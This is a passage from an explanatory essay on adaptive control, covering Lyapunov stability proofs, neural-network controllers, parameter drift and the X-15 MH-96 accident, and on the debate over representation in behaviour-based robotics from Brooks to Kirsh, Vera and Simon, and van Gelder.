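Putting this into the first equation gives x′ = (a + bkₓ)x + bkᵣr. The machine therefore matches the reference model exactly when the gains have the ideal values

Kₓ = −(a + aₘ)/b and Kᵣ = aₘ/b

A designer who knew a and b could calculate these values and stop there. Otherwise, the controller starts from a guess and changes both gains using the error, e = x − xₘ:

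kₓ′ = −gex

kᵣ′ = −ger

where g is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose that x is positive and too high, so e is positive as well. Then kₓ falls, u falls with it, and x comes down. If x is close to zero, kₓ barely changes, because it is contributing almost nothing to the command. All this depends on b being positive. If a technician had connected the controls backwards, every correction would make the error worse.

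It isn't obvious that the process settles down, since the machine and its gains are both changing and each affects the other. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, a non-negative measure of distance from a goal state. If the measure never rises as the system moves, the goal state is stable. Here the goal state is zero error with ideal gains. Write dₓ = kₓ − Kₓ and dᵣ = kᵣ − Kᵣ for the amounts by which the gains are wrong, and let

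V = ½e² + (b/2g)(dₓ² + dᵣ²)

V is zero only at the goal state. The proof has four steps:

1. Subtract the reference model from the machine's equation, using the ideal gains to simplify. This gives e′ = −aₘe + b(dₓx + dᵣr).
2. Differentiate V. As long as a and b are constant, dₓ and dᵣ change at the same rates as the gains, so V′ = ee′ + (b/g)(dₓkₓ′ + dᵣkᵣ′).
3. Substitute for e′. The first term becomes −aₘe² + be(dₓx + dᵣr).
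4. Substitute the two adaptation laws. The second term becomes −be(dₓx + dᵣr), which cancels everything in the first except −aₘe².

The result is V′ = −aₘe², which is never positive. The designer chooses the adaptation laws to cancel the terms containing dₓ and dᵣ, which cannot be measured.

Since V cannot rise, the error and the gains stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of e² over all future time is at most the initial value of V divided by aₘ. If the command r is bounded, e cannot change fast enough to keep producing ever briefer spikes, so it must tend to zero.

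### Losing three-quarters of the controls

Let a = 1, b = 1 and aₘ = 2. Because a is positive, x diverges if the controller does nothing. The ideal gains are Kₓ = −3 and Kᵣ = 2, which give x′ = −2x + 2r, as intended.

If damage cuts b to 0.25, the machine with its old gains follows x′ = 0.25x + 0.5r. The coefficient of x is now positive, so the loop is unstable and any deviation doubles about every 2.8 seconds. The new ideal gains are −3/0.25 = −12 and 2/0.25 = 8.

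The table shows what happens if the command r stays at 1, x is 1 when the damage occurs, and g = 1. The values are numerical solutions of the equations.

| | Gains stay fixed | Gains adapt |
|---|---|---|
| x after 1.6 seconds | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| x after 5.4 seconds | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| x in the long run | grows without limit | settles at 1 |
| Gains in the long run | −3 and 2 | about −5.6 and 1.6 |

Adaptation brings the machine back under control, but the final gains are far from the ideal values of −12 and 8. The error still falls to zero because a constant command provides very little information about the gains. Holding x at 1 requires 1 + 0.25(kₓ + kᵣ) = 0, so the two gains must add up to −4. The ideal pair meets this condition, as do −5.6 and 1.6. Once the error is zero, both adaptation laws stop changing the gains, and V stays at the level it has reached.

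The wrong gains matter when the pilot next moves the stick. The aircraft now responds roughly as x′ = −0.4x + 0.4r, which is five times slower than the reference model, so the error comes back and adaptation starts again. A command that keeps varying, such as a steady sine wave, would eventually bring both gains to their ideal values. Engineers call this persistent excitation, but it would make the aircraft wobble, which pilots and passengers would rather avoid.

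The proof also allows large errors while the controller adapts. Immediately after the damage, V is about 14.6, which guarantees only that the error will never exceed 5.4, for a command of 1. The error actually peaked at about 0.94, so x still nearly doubled. *An Adaptive Control Technology for Safety of a GTM-like Aircraft* (Matsutani, Gibson and colleagues, 2009) makes the same point about an aircraft recovering from an upset, where proving that the response is bounded does not show that it stays within safe limits.

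Raising g helps in theory, since the guaranteed limit falls to 0.54 when g = 100. But fast adaptation can be dangerous on a real machine because its actuators take time to move.

### Adding a neural network

So far the unknowns have been two numbers. A robot arm also has friction, shifting loads and forces that one joint exerts on another, and the designer may not have an equation for any of them. A neural network can estimate their effect so that the controller can cancel it.

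Suppose that x′ = f(x) + u, where f is an unknown function. The network represents f as a weighted sum of fixed functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each of which responds to one small range of x. The controller subtracts the network's output from its command:

u = −aₘx + aₘr − (w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …)

Each weight changes according to wᵢ′ = geφᵢ(x), so the controller mainly adjusts the weights that are active when the error occurs. If some set of weights represented f exactly, the earlier proof would carry over almost line for line. A finite network usually leaves an approximation error, ε, even with the best possible weights. The cancellation then leaves an extra term:

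V′ = −aₘe² + eε

If ε never exceeds 0.1 in size and aₘ = 2, V falls whenever the error is larger in size than 0.1/2 = 0.05. Inside the band from −0.05 to 0.05, V may rise, so the proof no longer shows that the error vanishes. It can still show that the error eventually stays close to the band if the designer also stops the weights from wandering, for example by switching off adaptation when the error is small. Control engineers call such an error "uniformly ultimately bounded". Kong, He and colleagues prove this property for a neural controller of a robot arm whose commands have a size limit known in advance. The limit is useful because the standard proof assumes that the motors can deliver whatever the controller commands.

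The guarantee also depends on x staying in the range that the network's functions cover. Outside it, ε could be any size.

Yichuang Jin, Tony Pipe and Alan Winfield, working in Bristol, were among the early researchers to prove stability for neural network control of robot arms. *Stable neural network control for manipulators* (Jin, Pipe and Winfield, 1993) gives a proof for two sorts of network with localised functions. The network could run on its own or alongside a conventional adaptive controller, and engineers could train it beforehand on what they already knew about the arm. *Robot trajectory control using neural networks* (Jin, Pipe and Winfield, 1994) reports that most work in the field was still empirical and that the lack of guarantees was keeping it out of industry. The paper tests the method on a simulated PUMA, a common industrial arm. Jin's page at the Bristol laboratory, *Yichuang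 Jin*, also mentions experiments on real arms. *Stable Adaptive Control of Robot Manipulators Using "Neural" Networks* (Sanner and Slotine, 1995) addresses the same problem.

These proofs apply to Lyapunov-based updates, which derive the change in the weights from the requirement that V must fall. Backpropagation, the usual training method, instead works out how each weight contributed to an error and changes it in the direction that would have reduced that error. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control* (2025) points out that this does not guarantee that the arm will remain stable while the weights are changing.

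Some designs rely more on training than on proof. Suresh and Kannan (2007), in *Direct adaptive neural flight control system for an unstable unmanned aircraft*, built a neural controller for a 5.5-kilogram tailless model aircraft that is unstable without active control. Such an aircraft can leave the range over which the network approximates accurately before the weights have had time to adjust. They therefore trained the network offline on short flights, then let it adapt online to damaged control surfaces, shifts in the centre of gravity and errors in the aerodynamic data. They tested it in simulation, including runs with a real actuator in the loop. Their argument assumes that the aircraft's response stays bounded during the short training flights.

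### Drift and neglected dynamics

The equation x′ = ax + bu leaves out sensor noise, gusts and the time an actuator takes to move. Any of these can cause an adaptive controller that works perfectly in theory to fail in practice.

Parameter drift is a slow change in the gains caused by something other than a real tracking error. Suppose the aircraft from the example is flying steadily with r = 0, so xₘ = 0 too, and the sensor picks up only noise. The measured error then equals the measured x, and the first adaptation law becomes kₓ′ = −gx². A square is never negative, so kₓ can only fall. If the average square of the noise is 0.01 and g = 1, kₓ falls by about 36 in an hour.

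In the simple equation this does no harm, because a more negative kₓ only makes the loop more stable. But Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in the 1980s that adaptive control can become unstable when the machine has dynamics that the equation leaves out. Their example behaved like y′ = −y + 2u at ordinary speeds, but commands also passed through a much faster lag, such as an actuator might introduce. Negative feedback of any strength is stable without the lag, but with it a feedback gain above about 17 produces growing oscillations, at roughly two and a half cycles a second. In their simulations, a command at certain frequencies or a small persistent disturbance was enough to drive adaptive gains into instability. At the drift rate in the previous paragraph, a gain that started at 1 would pass 17 in under half an hour.

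Drift in the gains is harder to notice without enough excitation. While the machine is barely moving, good and bad gains produce nearly the same output, and the effect of bad gains appears at the next large manoeuvre.

One common remedy is leakage, an extra term that keeps pulling each gain back:

kₓ′ = −gex − σkₓ

The constant σ sets the strength of the leakage, which limits drift but also pulls on correct gains, so some tracking error usually remains. Matsutani and colleagues reduced this error by keeping an ordinary fixed controller and applying leakage only to the adaptive correction added to it. When there is little error to correct, the system returns to the fixed design. Their adaptive laws also estimate how much of the error comes from actuators hitting their limits and exclude that part from adaptation. Otherwise the controller would keep changing its gains in response to an error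 that those changes could not remove.

They tested this on a simulation of the C-5, a large military transport aircraft. For each kind of damage, they looked for the largest change the aircraft could take before it failed to meet one of three requirements: a structural load limit of 2.5 g, a satisfactory final state, and acceptable tracking on the way to that state.

| Damage | Fixed controller | With adaptation |
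|---|---|---|
| Both elevators lose effectiveness | 33% | 42% |
| One aileron loses effectiveness | 14% | 20% |
| Both ailerons lose effectiveness | 6.6% | 10% |
| Centre of gravity shifts sideways (share of wingspan) | 0.29% | 0.69% |

Adaptation improved all these margins, but the aircraft still could not have tolerated a loss of 11 per cent in both ailerons.

### The X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to about 45,000 feet and released. Its controls had to work both in dense air and at the edge of space, where the tail surfaces had almost no air to push against. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers its 65 flights, which began in December 1961.

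The MH-96 had a reference model much like the one in the example. In pitch, the desired response had a time constant of half a second, equivalent to aₘ = 2. The system multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rotation rates by a gain and sent the result to the tail. It raised the gain until the aircraft's controls began to oscillate slightly, on the edge of instability, and then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. This method was not derived from a Lyapunov function. The engineers reasoned that the highest gain the aircraft could tolerate would make it follow the model closely at any speed or height.

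The adaptive system on one of the three X-15s mostly worked. It did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and it coped with changes to the aircraft, including half an inch of experimental coating on one side of the tail. During re-entry it was clearly better than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s, because its higher gain damped out swings before the aircraft reached denser air. In most other phases of flight, pilots rated the two types of system about the same. NASA explains this partly by saying that the fixed gains already gave enough damping, and pilots could not feel the benefit of more.

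The flights also produced real examples of the theoretical problems. One was lack of excitation followed by drift. The X-15's control linkages had some slack, which could absorb a very small oscillation before it moved the tail. In smooth flight, the MH-96 therefore detected no oscillation and raised the gain past the safe limit. When the next disturbance took up the slack, the controls shook. Electrical noise lowered the gain instead, because the system registered it as oscillation.

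Saturation was more dangerous. A large command could push the electronics to their limits and mask the small oscillation the gain changer was supposed to detect, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The oscillation grew until the tail surfaces were moving at their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second, and then sustained itself. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so when the controller used all their movement for pitch, none was left for roll. As a result, the pilot briefly lost roll control on two flights.

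On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The sequence below comes from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr).

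- **10:31:07.** A minute after release, the motor of an experiment in the wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight data computer and instruments, and the pitch and roll dampers later disengaged.
- **10:31:40.** Adams began a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre and exceeded the specified bank angles. The nose started to drift slowly to the right.
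- **10:33:05.** He switched to manual control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air. Ground controllers kept telling him that the flight looked good.
- **10:34:01.** He reported a spin.
- **10:34:30.** After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, into an upside-down dive at 45 degrees.
- **10:34:37.** The MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed.
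- **10:34:54.** The aircraft began to break up.

The violent oscillation started more than half a minute after Adams reported the spin, so it cannot have caused the spin. Barshi and colleagues attribute the accident to the electrical disturbance, and ultimately to managers who had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment. They also fault the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams to the malfunctions. They think he would very likely have survived if the controllers had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

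The adaptive controller was, however, central to the last 20 seconds. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, and its design allowed a fault in the system to interfere with the pilot's control. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to structural loads from the oscillating tail. NASA's 1971 account puts more weight on the saturated controller's failure to damp the motions left over from the spin. In both accounts, the aircraft had come out of the spin, but its controller then prevented a full recovery. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that he forgot to. He was handling several malfunctions and a heavy load of experiments at the time.

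The original accident board focused partly on Adams. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, it recommended screening future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo and giving ground controllers a display of the aircraft's heading. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) argue in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that failures in the electrical power, flight controls and instruments shaped his decisions.

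In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) simulated the X-15 and its MH-96 controller to test whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the control surface on one side of the tail. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft's heading drifted by about 15 degrees before it went into a spinning dive. With a controller based on a reference model, a stability proof and explicit allowance for saturation, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same loss and finished the manoeuvre.

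Dydek and colleagues conclude that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe. This conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. The real disturbance was electrical noise that affected several systems, and the simulation used an 80 per cent loss of control effectiveness as a convenient substitute. It also used an automatic outer loop in place of Adams, which left out pilot errors such as misreading an instrument or forgetting to turn a system off. And the simulated aircraft with the MH-96 never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one did. The simulation is good evidence that a modern design can survive a sudden loss of control effectiveness that the old gain changer could not, but it is much weaker evidence about what would have happened to Adams.

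## Whether the difference is about representation

The X-15's adaptive controller tended to settle on a lower gain in thick air than in thin air, because the tail surfaces had more effect there. An engineer could therefore have used the gain as a rough gauge of how thick the air was, although nobody designed it to describe anything. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether internal states like this are representations. If they are, behaviour-based machines also represent the world, and must differ from symbolic reasoning systems in some other way.

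### Brooks's argument

Brooks argued against central world models from roughly four premises:

1. A robot can usually sense what it needs to know when it needs to know it.
2. Stored models go out of date, and nobody can build a complete one anyway.
3. Simple competences, such as avoiding obstacles, need no central model.
4. Designers can build higher intelligence on top of simple competences, as evolution did.

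In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks concluded that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building most of an intelligent system. Jordanous (2020) quotes the line in a history of the paper.

A robot cannot always perceive what it needs to know. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) cite Jill Larkin's study of people making coffee. Of 100 errors, 70 happened because something crucial was out of sight. One example was whether the pot was already full, which someone who remembered filling it would know without looking.

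Models go out of date, but some of the information in them lasts much longer than the rest. The stored position of a walking person is useless within seconds, while that of a wall may be good for decades. This is a reason to be careful about what goes into a model, but only a weak reason to avoid using models altogether.

Allen and Genghis are good evidence that simple competences need no central model, but much weaker evidence that higher intelligence needs none. Brooks wrote in 1991 that nobody could yet say whether his approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems, and that symbolic AI was in no better position. Even if his approach does scale, the upper layers might contain a world model, as his original plan allowed.

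Brooks also wrote that at very simple levels of intelligence, explicit models of the world "simply get in the way" (quoted in Hoffmann and Pfeifer's 2018 paper *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*). When critics took him to be ruling out all representation, he called the criticism "invalid". He said that he had rejected traditional kinds of representation and explicit representations of goals, but that a layer could hold a partial model of whatever mattered to its task.

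His example was Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built with a map spread through its controller. Toto wandered around offices, following walls and furniture, while one layer looked out for landmarks. Each new landmark got its own node, a small group of finite-state machines with links to the nodes of neighbouring landmarks. To send the robot somewhere, a higher layer excited the node for that place:

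1. The excitation spread from node to node, adding up the distance on the way.
2. When it reached the node for the robot's current position, it supplied the direction of the shortest route.
3. The robot moved to the next landmark, whose node became the current one and supplied the next direction.

Brooks concluded that such machines can have goals, plans and expectations without central, manipulable or symbolic representations. But an excited node that stands for the destination looks very much like an explicit representation of a goal. Toto does lack a central store that every task consults. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, also contrasts Brooks's proposal with the view of an intelligent agent as a central processor of representations. Müller finds the proposal promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones.

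### Three definitions of representation

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, replied to Brooks in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that Brooks's robots were full of wires whose messages varied with things outside. If that is enough for representation, the robots have plenty of it. Kirsh thought Brooks must mean something narrower. At least three definitions are in use:

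- **Covariation.** A state represents a thing if it varies reliably with that thing.
- **Stand-in.** A state represents a thing if the machine can use the state in its place when the thing is out of reach of the sensors.
- **Symbolic.** A state represents a thing if it belongs to a notation whose elements the machine can recombine, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement.

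A simple stand-in is a forward model, which predicts the next sensor reading from the current one and a motor command. Hoffmann and Pfeifer note that even insects have forward models, and that some researchers treat such internal simulation as the hallmark of cognition. This kind of prediction is still very different from symbolic reasoning.

| | Covariation | Stand-in | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
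| Allen's summed push from obstacles | Yes | No | No |
| Toto's map | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shakey's stored facts | Yes, while sensing keeps them accurate | Yes | Yes |

Brooks's claim that his robots had no representations is true if representations must be symbols, but it is false for all of them if an internal state only has to covary with something in the world. If a representation must stand in for something absent, Toto's map is one and Allen's push away from obstacles is not, even though the same sort of finite-state machine computes both.

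### Tasks that need concepts

Kirsh granted Brooks a good deal. Someone doing a jigsaw can usually find the next piece by looking, without planning ahead, because a correct piece never blocks a later one. A robot might recognise every door in a building from two corners in the right arrangement. Kirsh expected perception to run out in five kinds of activity:

- predicting what other agents will do
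- preparing for events beyond the range of the senses
- using information from someone else's point of view, such as a recipe or advice
- solving problems, such as how much paper a parcel needs
- doing things that no stimulus prompts, such as much of conversation and music

Making tea combines these with simpler skills. A robot could pour and stir by reacting to what it senses, but it also has to bring enough cups for the guests and arrange them on the tray so that they don't fall on the way to the parlour. Learning is also a problem, because a module that grasps drinks cans by looking for a red streak won't help with a coffee cup. The robot cannot notice what the can and the cup have in common unless it has a more abstract description of both.

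Toto is a partial reply, since it can head for a place it cannot sense, but it does not answer Kirsh's point about recombining elements. If someone told Toto that the corridor by the kitchen will be closed until Friday, it could not use the information. Matarić could have added a switch that turns off a link in the map, but the next piece of advice might need another mechanism.

Brooks could also answer that reasoning with concepts is too slow for most of what people do. Kirsh's counterexample was speech, in which people choose among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds. Some conceptual processing must therefore be fast, though he admitted that nobody knew how it worked. He described the challenge from Brooks's camp as the claim that 97 per cent of human activity is free of concepts. He thought there was no definite answer to whether this is true, because it depends on how one counts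 activities.

Kirsh did not claim that concepts must be stored as sentences, and he allowed that another kind of machine might have the same abilities without any identifiable symbols inside it. Large language models make this more than a theoretical possibility, because they can follow advice given in ordinary language without consulting a list of explicit rules.

### Absent and abstract objects

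Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made a related objection in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), arguing that opponents of representation had chosen easy cases, in which whatever guides the behaviour is present and easy to detect. They called other problems "representation-hungry" because these concern something absent, or something abstract with no common physical sign. For example, the valuable objects in a room might be a ring, a stamp and a scribbled letter, which share no shape or colour.

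Vera and Simon give a good example of behaviour that depends on something absent. If a person carries a chimpanzee by a roundabout route to hidden food, in an area the animal knows, the chimpanzee will later return to the food by the most direct route. It can't see the food when it sets off, so its internal state must differ from that of a chimpanzee that was never shown the hiding place.

One reply is that a robot can leave the record in the world instead of storing it internally. The robot Herbert, for example, turned one way or the other at doors depending on whether it was holding a can. People mark trails for the same reason. Kirsh answered that marking is often impractical, and that a traveller who turns back without marks must recognise landmarks from the opposite direction, which requires more than a stored snapshot.

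Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, reply that these cases cannot settle the argument. They argue that thinking about absent things requires representations only if more basic forms of cognition require them too. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, concedes that opponents of representation failed to convince the other side with their earlier replies, and offers them a new way to handle the problem.

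An engineer does not have to settle this question. The chimpanzee needs an internal state that lasts after the food is out of sight. A purely reactive controller could not match its behaviour unless the surroundings stored that information, but a behaviour-based controller with memory might.

### Situated machines as symbol systems

Vera and Simon made a different criticism, arguing that situated machines were symbolic all along. Simon had co-developed the physical symbol system hypothesis. They defined symbols as patterns that a machine can tell apart and that denote something, such as an object, a sensation or a movement.

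To show that a symbolic program could be situated, they described two ways to solve the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from peg A to peg C, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. One program breaks the task into smaller and smaller stacks and keeps a list of unfinished goals in memory. It never looks at the pegs. The other keeps no such list, and works from what it can see:

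1. Find the largest disk that is not yet on peg C.
2. If it can move there, move it.
3. If not, find the largest disk in the way and try to move that one to the remaining peg. If something blocks that disk too, apply the same rule again.
4. After each move, look at the pegs and start from step 1.

With three disks, this program first moves the smallest to C and the middle one to B. If a bystander then puts the smallest disk back on A, on top of the largest, the program detects a small disk in the way, moves it to B and carries on. The program with the list would look for the small disk on C, and Vera and Simon say it would be in "deep and incurable trouble". They add that beginners often use versions of the visual method and move towards planning as they improve.

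The example shows that explicit rules are compatible with situated action. Vera and Simon's further claim, that Brooks's robots are "orthodox symbol systems", is harder to accept. They reasoned that Allen turns sonar readings into symbols, evaluates them and produces symbols for motor actions. By that standard, a thermostat's switch has two symbols, one for warm and one for cold. Their full definition also requires a memory that stores structures built from symbols, but Allen's registers held little more than the latest messages.

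Clancey (1993), in a reply also called *Situated Action*, rejected the idea that structures in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols people write. He was willing to call words, smoke signals and maps in the brain "symbols", but thought a science of symbols had to distinguish between these forms of representing. This seems right for robots too. If a sonar reading and INROOM(ROBOT,R1) are both symbols, engineers still need a way to say that only the second can take part in a proof.

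### The steam-engine governor

Tim van Gelder's *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) made a steam-engine governor the standard example in this debate. The governor James Watt used in the eighteenth century has a vertical spindle that turns with the engine and two hinged arms with heavy balls that hang from it. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

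Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary computer that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's device has no such sequence of steps. If the arms have length l and make an angle θ with the spindle, which turns at a rate of s radians per second, the angle obeys

θ″ = s² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where g is gravity, r is friction and each dash marks a rate of change. When the angle is steady, both rates of change are zero, which leaves cos θ = g/(ls²). With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute and 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute.

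Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, partly because the two match only when the engine is running steadily. If the speed jumps from 50 to 60 turns, the arms are still at 44 degrees for an instant. He also argued that the arms and the engine continuously affect each other, so their relationship is too close for one simply to stand for the other. Finally, he argued that talk of representation adds nothing to the equation.

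The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle represents the speed because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses that information. His view gets some support from the fact that if someone bends an arm, the engine will run steadily at the wrong speed. The natural explanation is that the angle then misrepresents the speed. But the angle cannot stand in for an absent engine. It varies with the speed after a short delay, so it meets the covariation definition but not the other two.

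### Knowledge compiled into circuits

In 1986, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, working at SRI, published a way of attributing knowledge to a machine that doesn't require it to store sentences. Under their definition, a machine knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that could occur while the machine is in its current internal state.

A robot with a single bit of memory, M, can know that a door is locked. A circuit sets M to 1 when the robot tries the handle and finds the door locked, and resets M to 0 when the robot opens the lock with its own key. If nobody else has a key, the door is locked in every possible situation in which M is 1, so the robot knows the door is locked when M is 1. If the caretaker also has a key, the robot with the same wiring no longer knows this, because the caretaker may have unlocked the door in the meantime. Whether the robot has knowledge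 therefore depends on its environment as well as its circuit.

The definition is broad. If room R2 is always empty when D1 is locked, the robot also knows that R2 is empty, even if none of its circuits use that fact. The definition is therefore better for checking a design than for explaining what a robot does.

With Rosenschein and Kaelbling's method, a designer could describe the task in symbols and have a compiler turn the description into a circuit that responds within a fixed time. As Brooks put it, an observer can talk about such a machine's beliefs and goals although it manipulates no symbolic structures as it runs. Kirsh thought that this sort of solution hid the concepts instead of removing them, since the designer had used them to work out the answers. The circuit could also be very large. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, and although a well-designed circuit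 can often be much smaller than a table of them all, it is not guaranteed to be.

In *Logic-Based Subsumption Architecture* (1999), Eyal Amir and Pedrito Maynard-Reid wrote each layer of a subsumption controller as a set of sentences in logic, with its own theorem prover to derive the outputs. A lower layer includes default assumptions, which hold until something contradicts them. For example, it might steer the robot away from obstacles on the assumption that no other heading applies. If a higher layer derives that the robot should head for the lift, the assumption fails and the lower layer derives a different command. They used the design to control a real wheeled robot.

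Dividing a controller into layers by task and doing without symbolic representation are separate choices, although Brooks made both. A designer can divide a robot's controller by task and still use symbols in every layer. A designer can also reason in symbols while building a robot that uses none.

### Three of Harper's arguments

Harper supported behaviour-based AI with an argument from blindsight. People with this condition consider themselves blind after brain damage, but may still flinch from an object that suddenly appears. Harper reasoned that damage to a single model would leave them seeing everything less confidently or seeing nothing. Since they can use vision for some tasks and not for others, he concluded that the brain has no single model.

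This overlooks the possibility of a brain with a unified model and some reflexes that bypass it. A sense-model-plan-act robot could have an extra range sensor wired straight to its brakes. If someone cut the camera cable, the robot could no longer find boxes or plan routes, but it would still stop in front of walls. That would not show that the undamaged robot had no world model. Similarly, in blindsight the primary visual cortex is damaged, but signals from the eyes also reach other brain areas by routes that avoid it. Some researchers also dispute that these patients see nothing. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that they have severely degraded conscious vision, which is close to one of the outcomes that Harper expected from a damaged model.

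Brooks had a better case in a patient known as TOB, who could talk sensibly about dolphins when he saw a picture of one, but thought a dolphin was a fish or a bird when someone asked him in words what it was. He had no such trouble with wheelbarrows. This counts against the idea that every task draws on a single store of knowledge in the same way. Still, Brooks wrote only that the human arrangement is clearly sufficient for intelligence, and that nobody knows whether it is necessary.

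Harper's guess that the automated car's world model was too slow to keep up with a shadow is also weak support, because the incident could equally be used to argue for more modelling. A reactive controller that steers by the strongest line in the picture would turn as soon as a shadow became that line, because it keeps no record that the road was straight a moment ago. A controller with a stored estimate of the lane could reject such a sudden bend, though it might also be slow to accept a real one.

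The demonstration was probably the one near San Diego in 1997. Some of the cars there came from Carnegie Mellon University and steered with RALPH, a program that matched patterns of brightness across the road against a template. If Nancy Leveson was riding in one of those cars, Harper was wrong to assume a symbolic world model.

His third argument was that replanning while the inputs change arbitrarily is "computationally intractable (NP-complete)". NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS-style planning with simple true-or-false facts. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These are at least as hard as the problems in NP and probably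 harder. One reason is that a plan can be so long that even checking it step by step takes too long. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, for example, has 1,048,575 moves. Planning becomes NP-complete if the question is only whether a reasonably short plan exists.

Even when a problem is intractable, a program that searches every possible state will eventually finish if the states are described by n true-or-false facts, because there are at most 2ⁿ of them. A faster processor doesn't change the problem's complexity class, but it does let the program handle a few more facts. If the search time doubles with each extra fact, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more in the same time.

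Bylander's result is about the worst case, and most planning tasks a robot faces may be much easier. The box example took two steps. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but there is a simple rule for choosing each one. A robot can also settle for a plan that is good enough.

The result does not favour reactive control either. Suppose a small, fast circuit always gave the right next move in any planning task of a certain size that had a short solution. Running the circuit in a simulated world and checking whether it reached the goal would then show whether a task had a short solution. That question is NP-complete, so such circuits would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, and nobody has found one. A reactive robot avoids the difficulty by handling fewer situations or accepting some wrong moves, and a planning robot can do the same.

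### Differences that remain

Planning machines and reactive machines differ in ways that matter to the people who build and check them, whatever the machines' internal states are called. Harper accepted symbolic reasoning for advisory systems partly because an engineer can find the facts and inferences behind an unsafe decision. Brooks acknowledged that it is sometimes hard to point to one place or event as the reason for an action by his own robots. The table compares the two extremes, and Toto, with its distributed map, falls between them.

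| | Planning over a stored world model | Purely reactive modules |
|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge sits | In explicit facts and action descriptions, which an engineer can read and change one at a time | In the wiring, the choice of sensors and the designer's assumptions about the surroundings |
| When decisions are made | During operation, before the robot acts, by comparing possible sequences of actions | Mostly at design time; current readings then select among the prepared responses |
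| What the robot must sense | Enough to keep the model accurate, including things it will need only later | A reliable cue for each module at the moment of action |
| How an engineer can trace an error | Look for a false fact, a wrong action description or a step that the robot carried out badly | Reconstruct the readings, the timing and the surroundings, then work out which module had control |

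## What each approach achieved and how robots now combine them

Few of the robots that people have bought are purely behaviour-based or purely symbolic. The best-selling product of behaviour-based robotics is the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner made by iRobot. Brooks founded the company in 1990 with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner. The first Roomba, released in 2002, had no map. It spiralled outwards, followed walls and changed direction after a bump, covering most of a room by crossing it many times. Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, put sales at more than 10 million and called the Roomba the most successful mass-market robot to date. According to Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, iRobot had put 55 million cleaning robots in homes by July 2026.

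Vacuuming suits a robot without a plan because the order of the work doesn't matter and the robot will probably pass over any missed patch later. But iRobot added camera-based maps to its top model in 2015, so not all of the 55 million robots are evidence that a robot can do without a world model.

People helped the field robots with planning too. Brooks traces Sojourner, the small rover that landed on Mars in 1997, to a project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that involved Angle. Sojourner steered round rocks by itself, but people on Earth chose where it should go. A soldier usually controlled iRobot's PackBot, a tracked robot for bomb disposal.

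Symbolic planning worked best in predictable surroundings. In May 1999, a NASA program called Remote Agent planned and ran the activities of the space probe Deep Space 1 for parts of several days. On the ground, the early hopes of running robots by theorem proving never really materialised, according to *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (Hoffmann and Patni, 2025).

A different kind of model spread instead, made of geometry and physics and updated many times a second. Hoffmann and Patni credit the agility of Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas to careful engineering and model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the robot's next movements and picks the best. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) lists mature map-building software among the reasons this is a golden age for putting robots to work.

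### Where layered behaviours stalled

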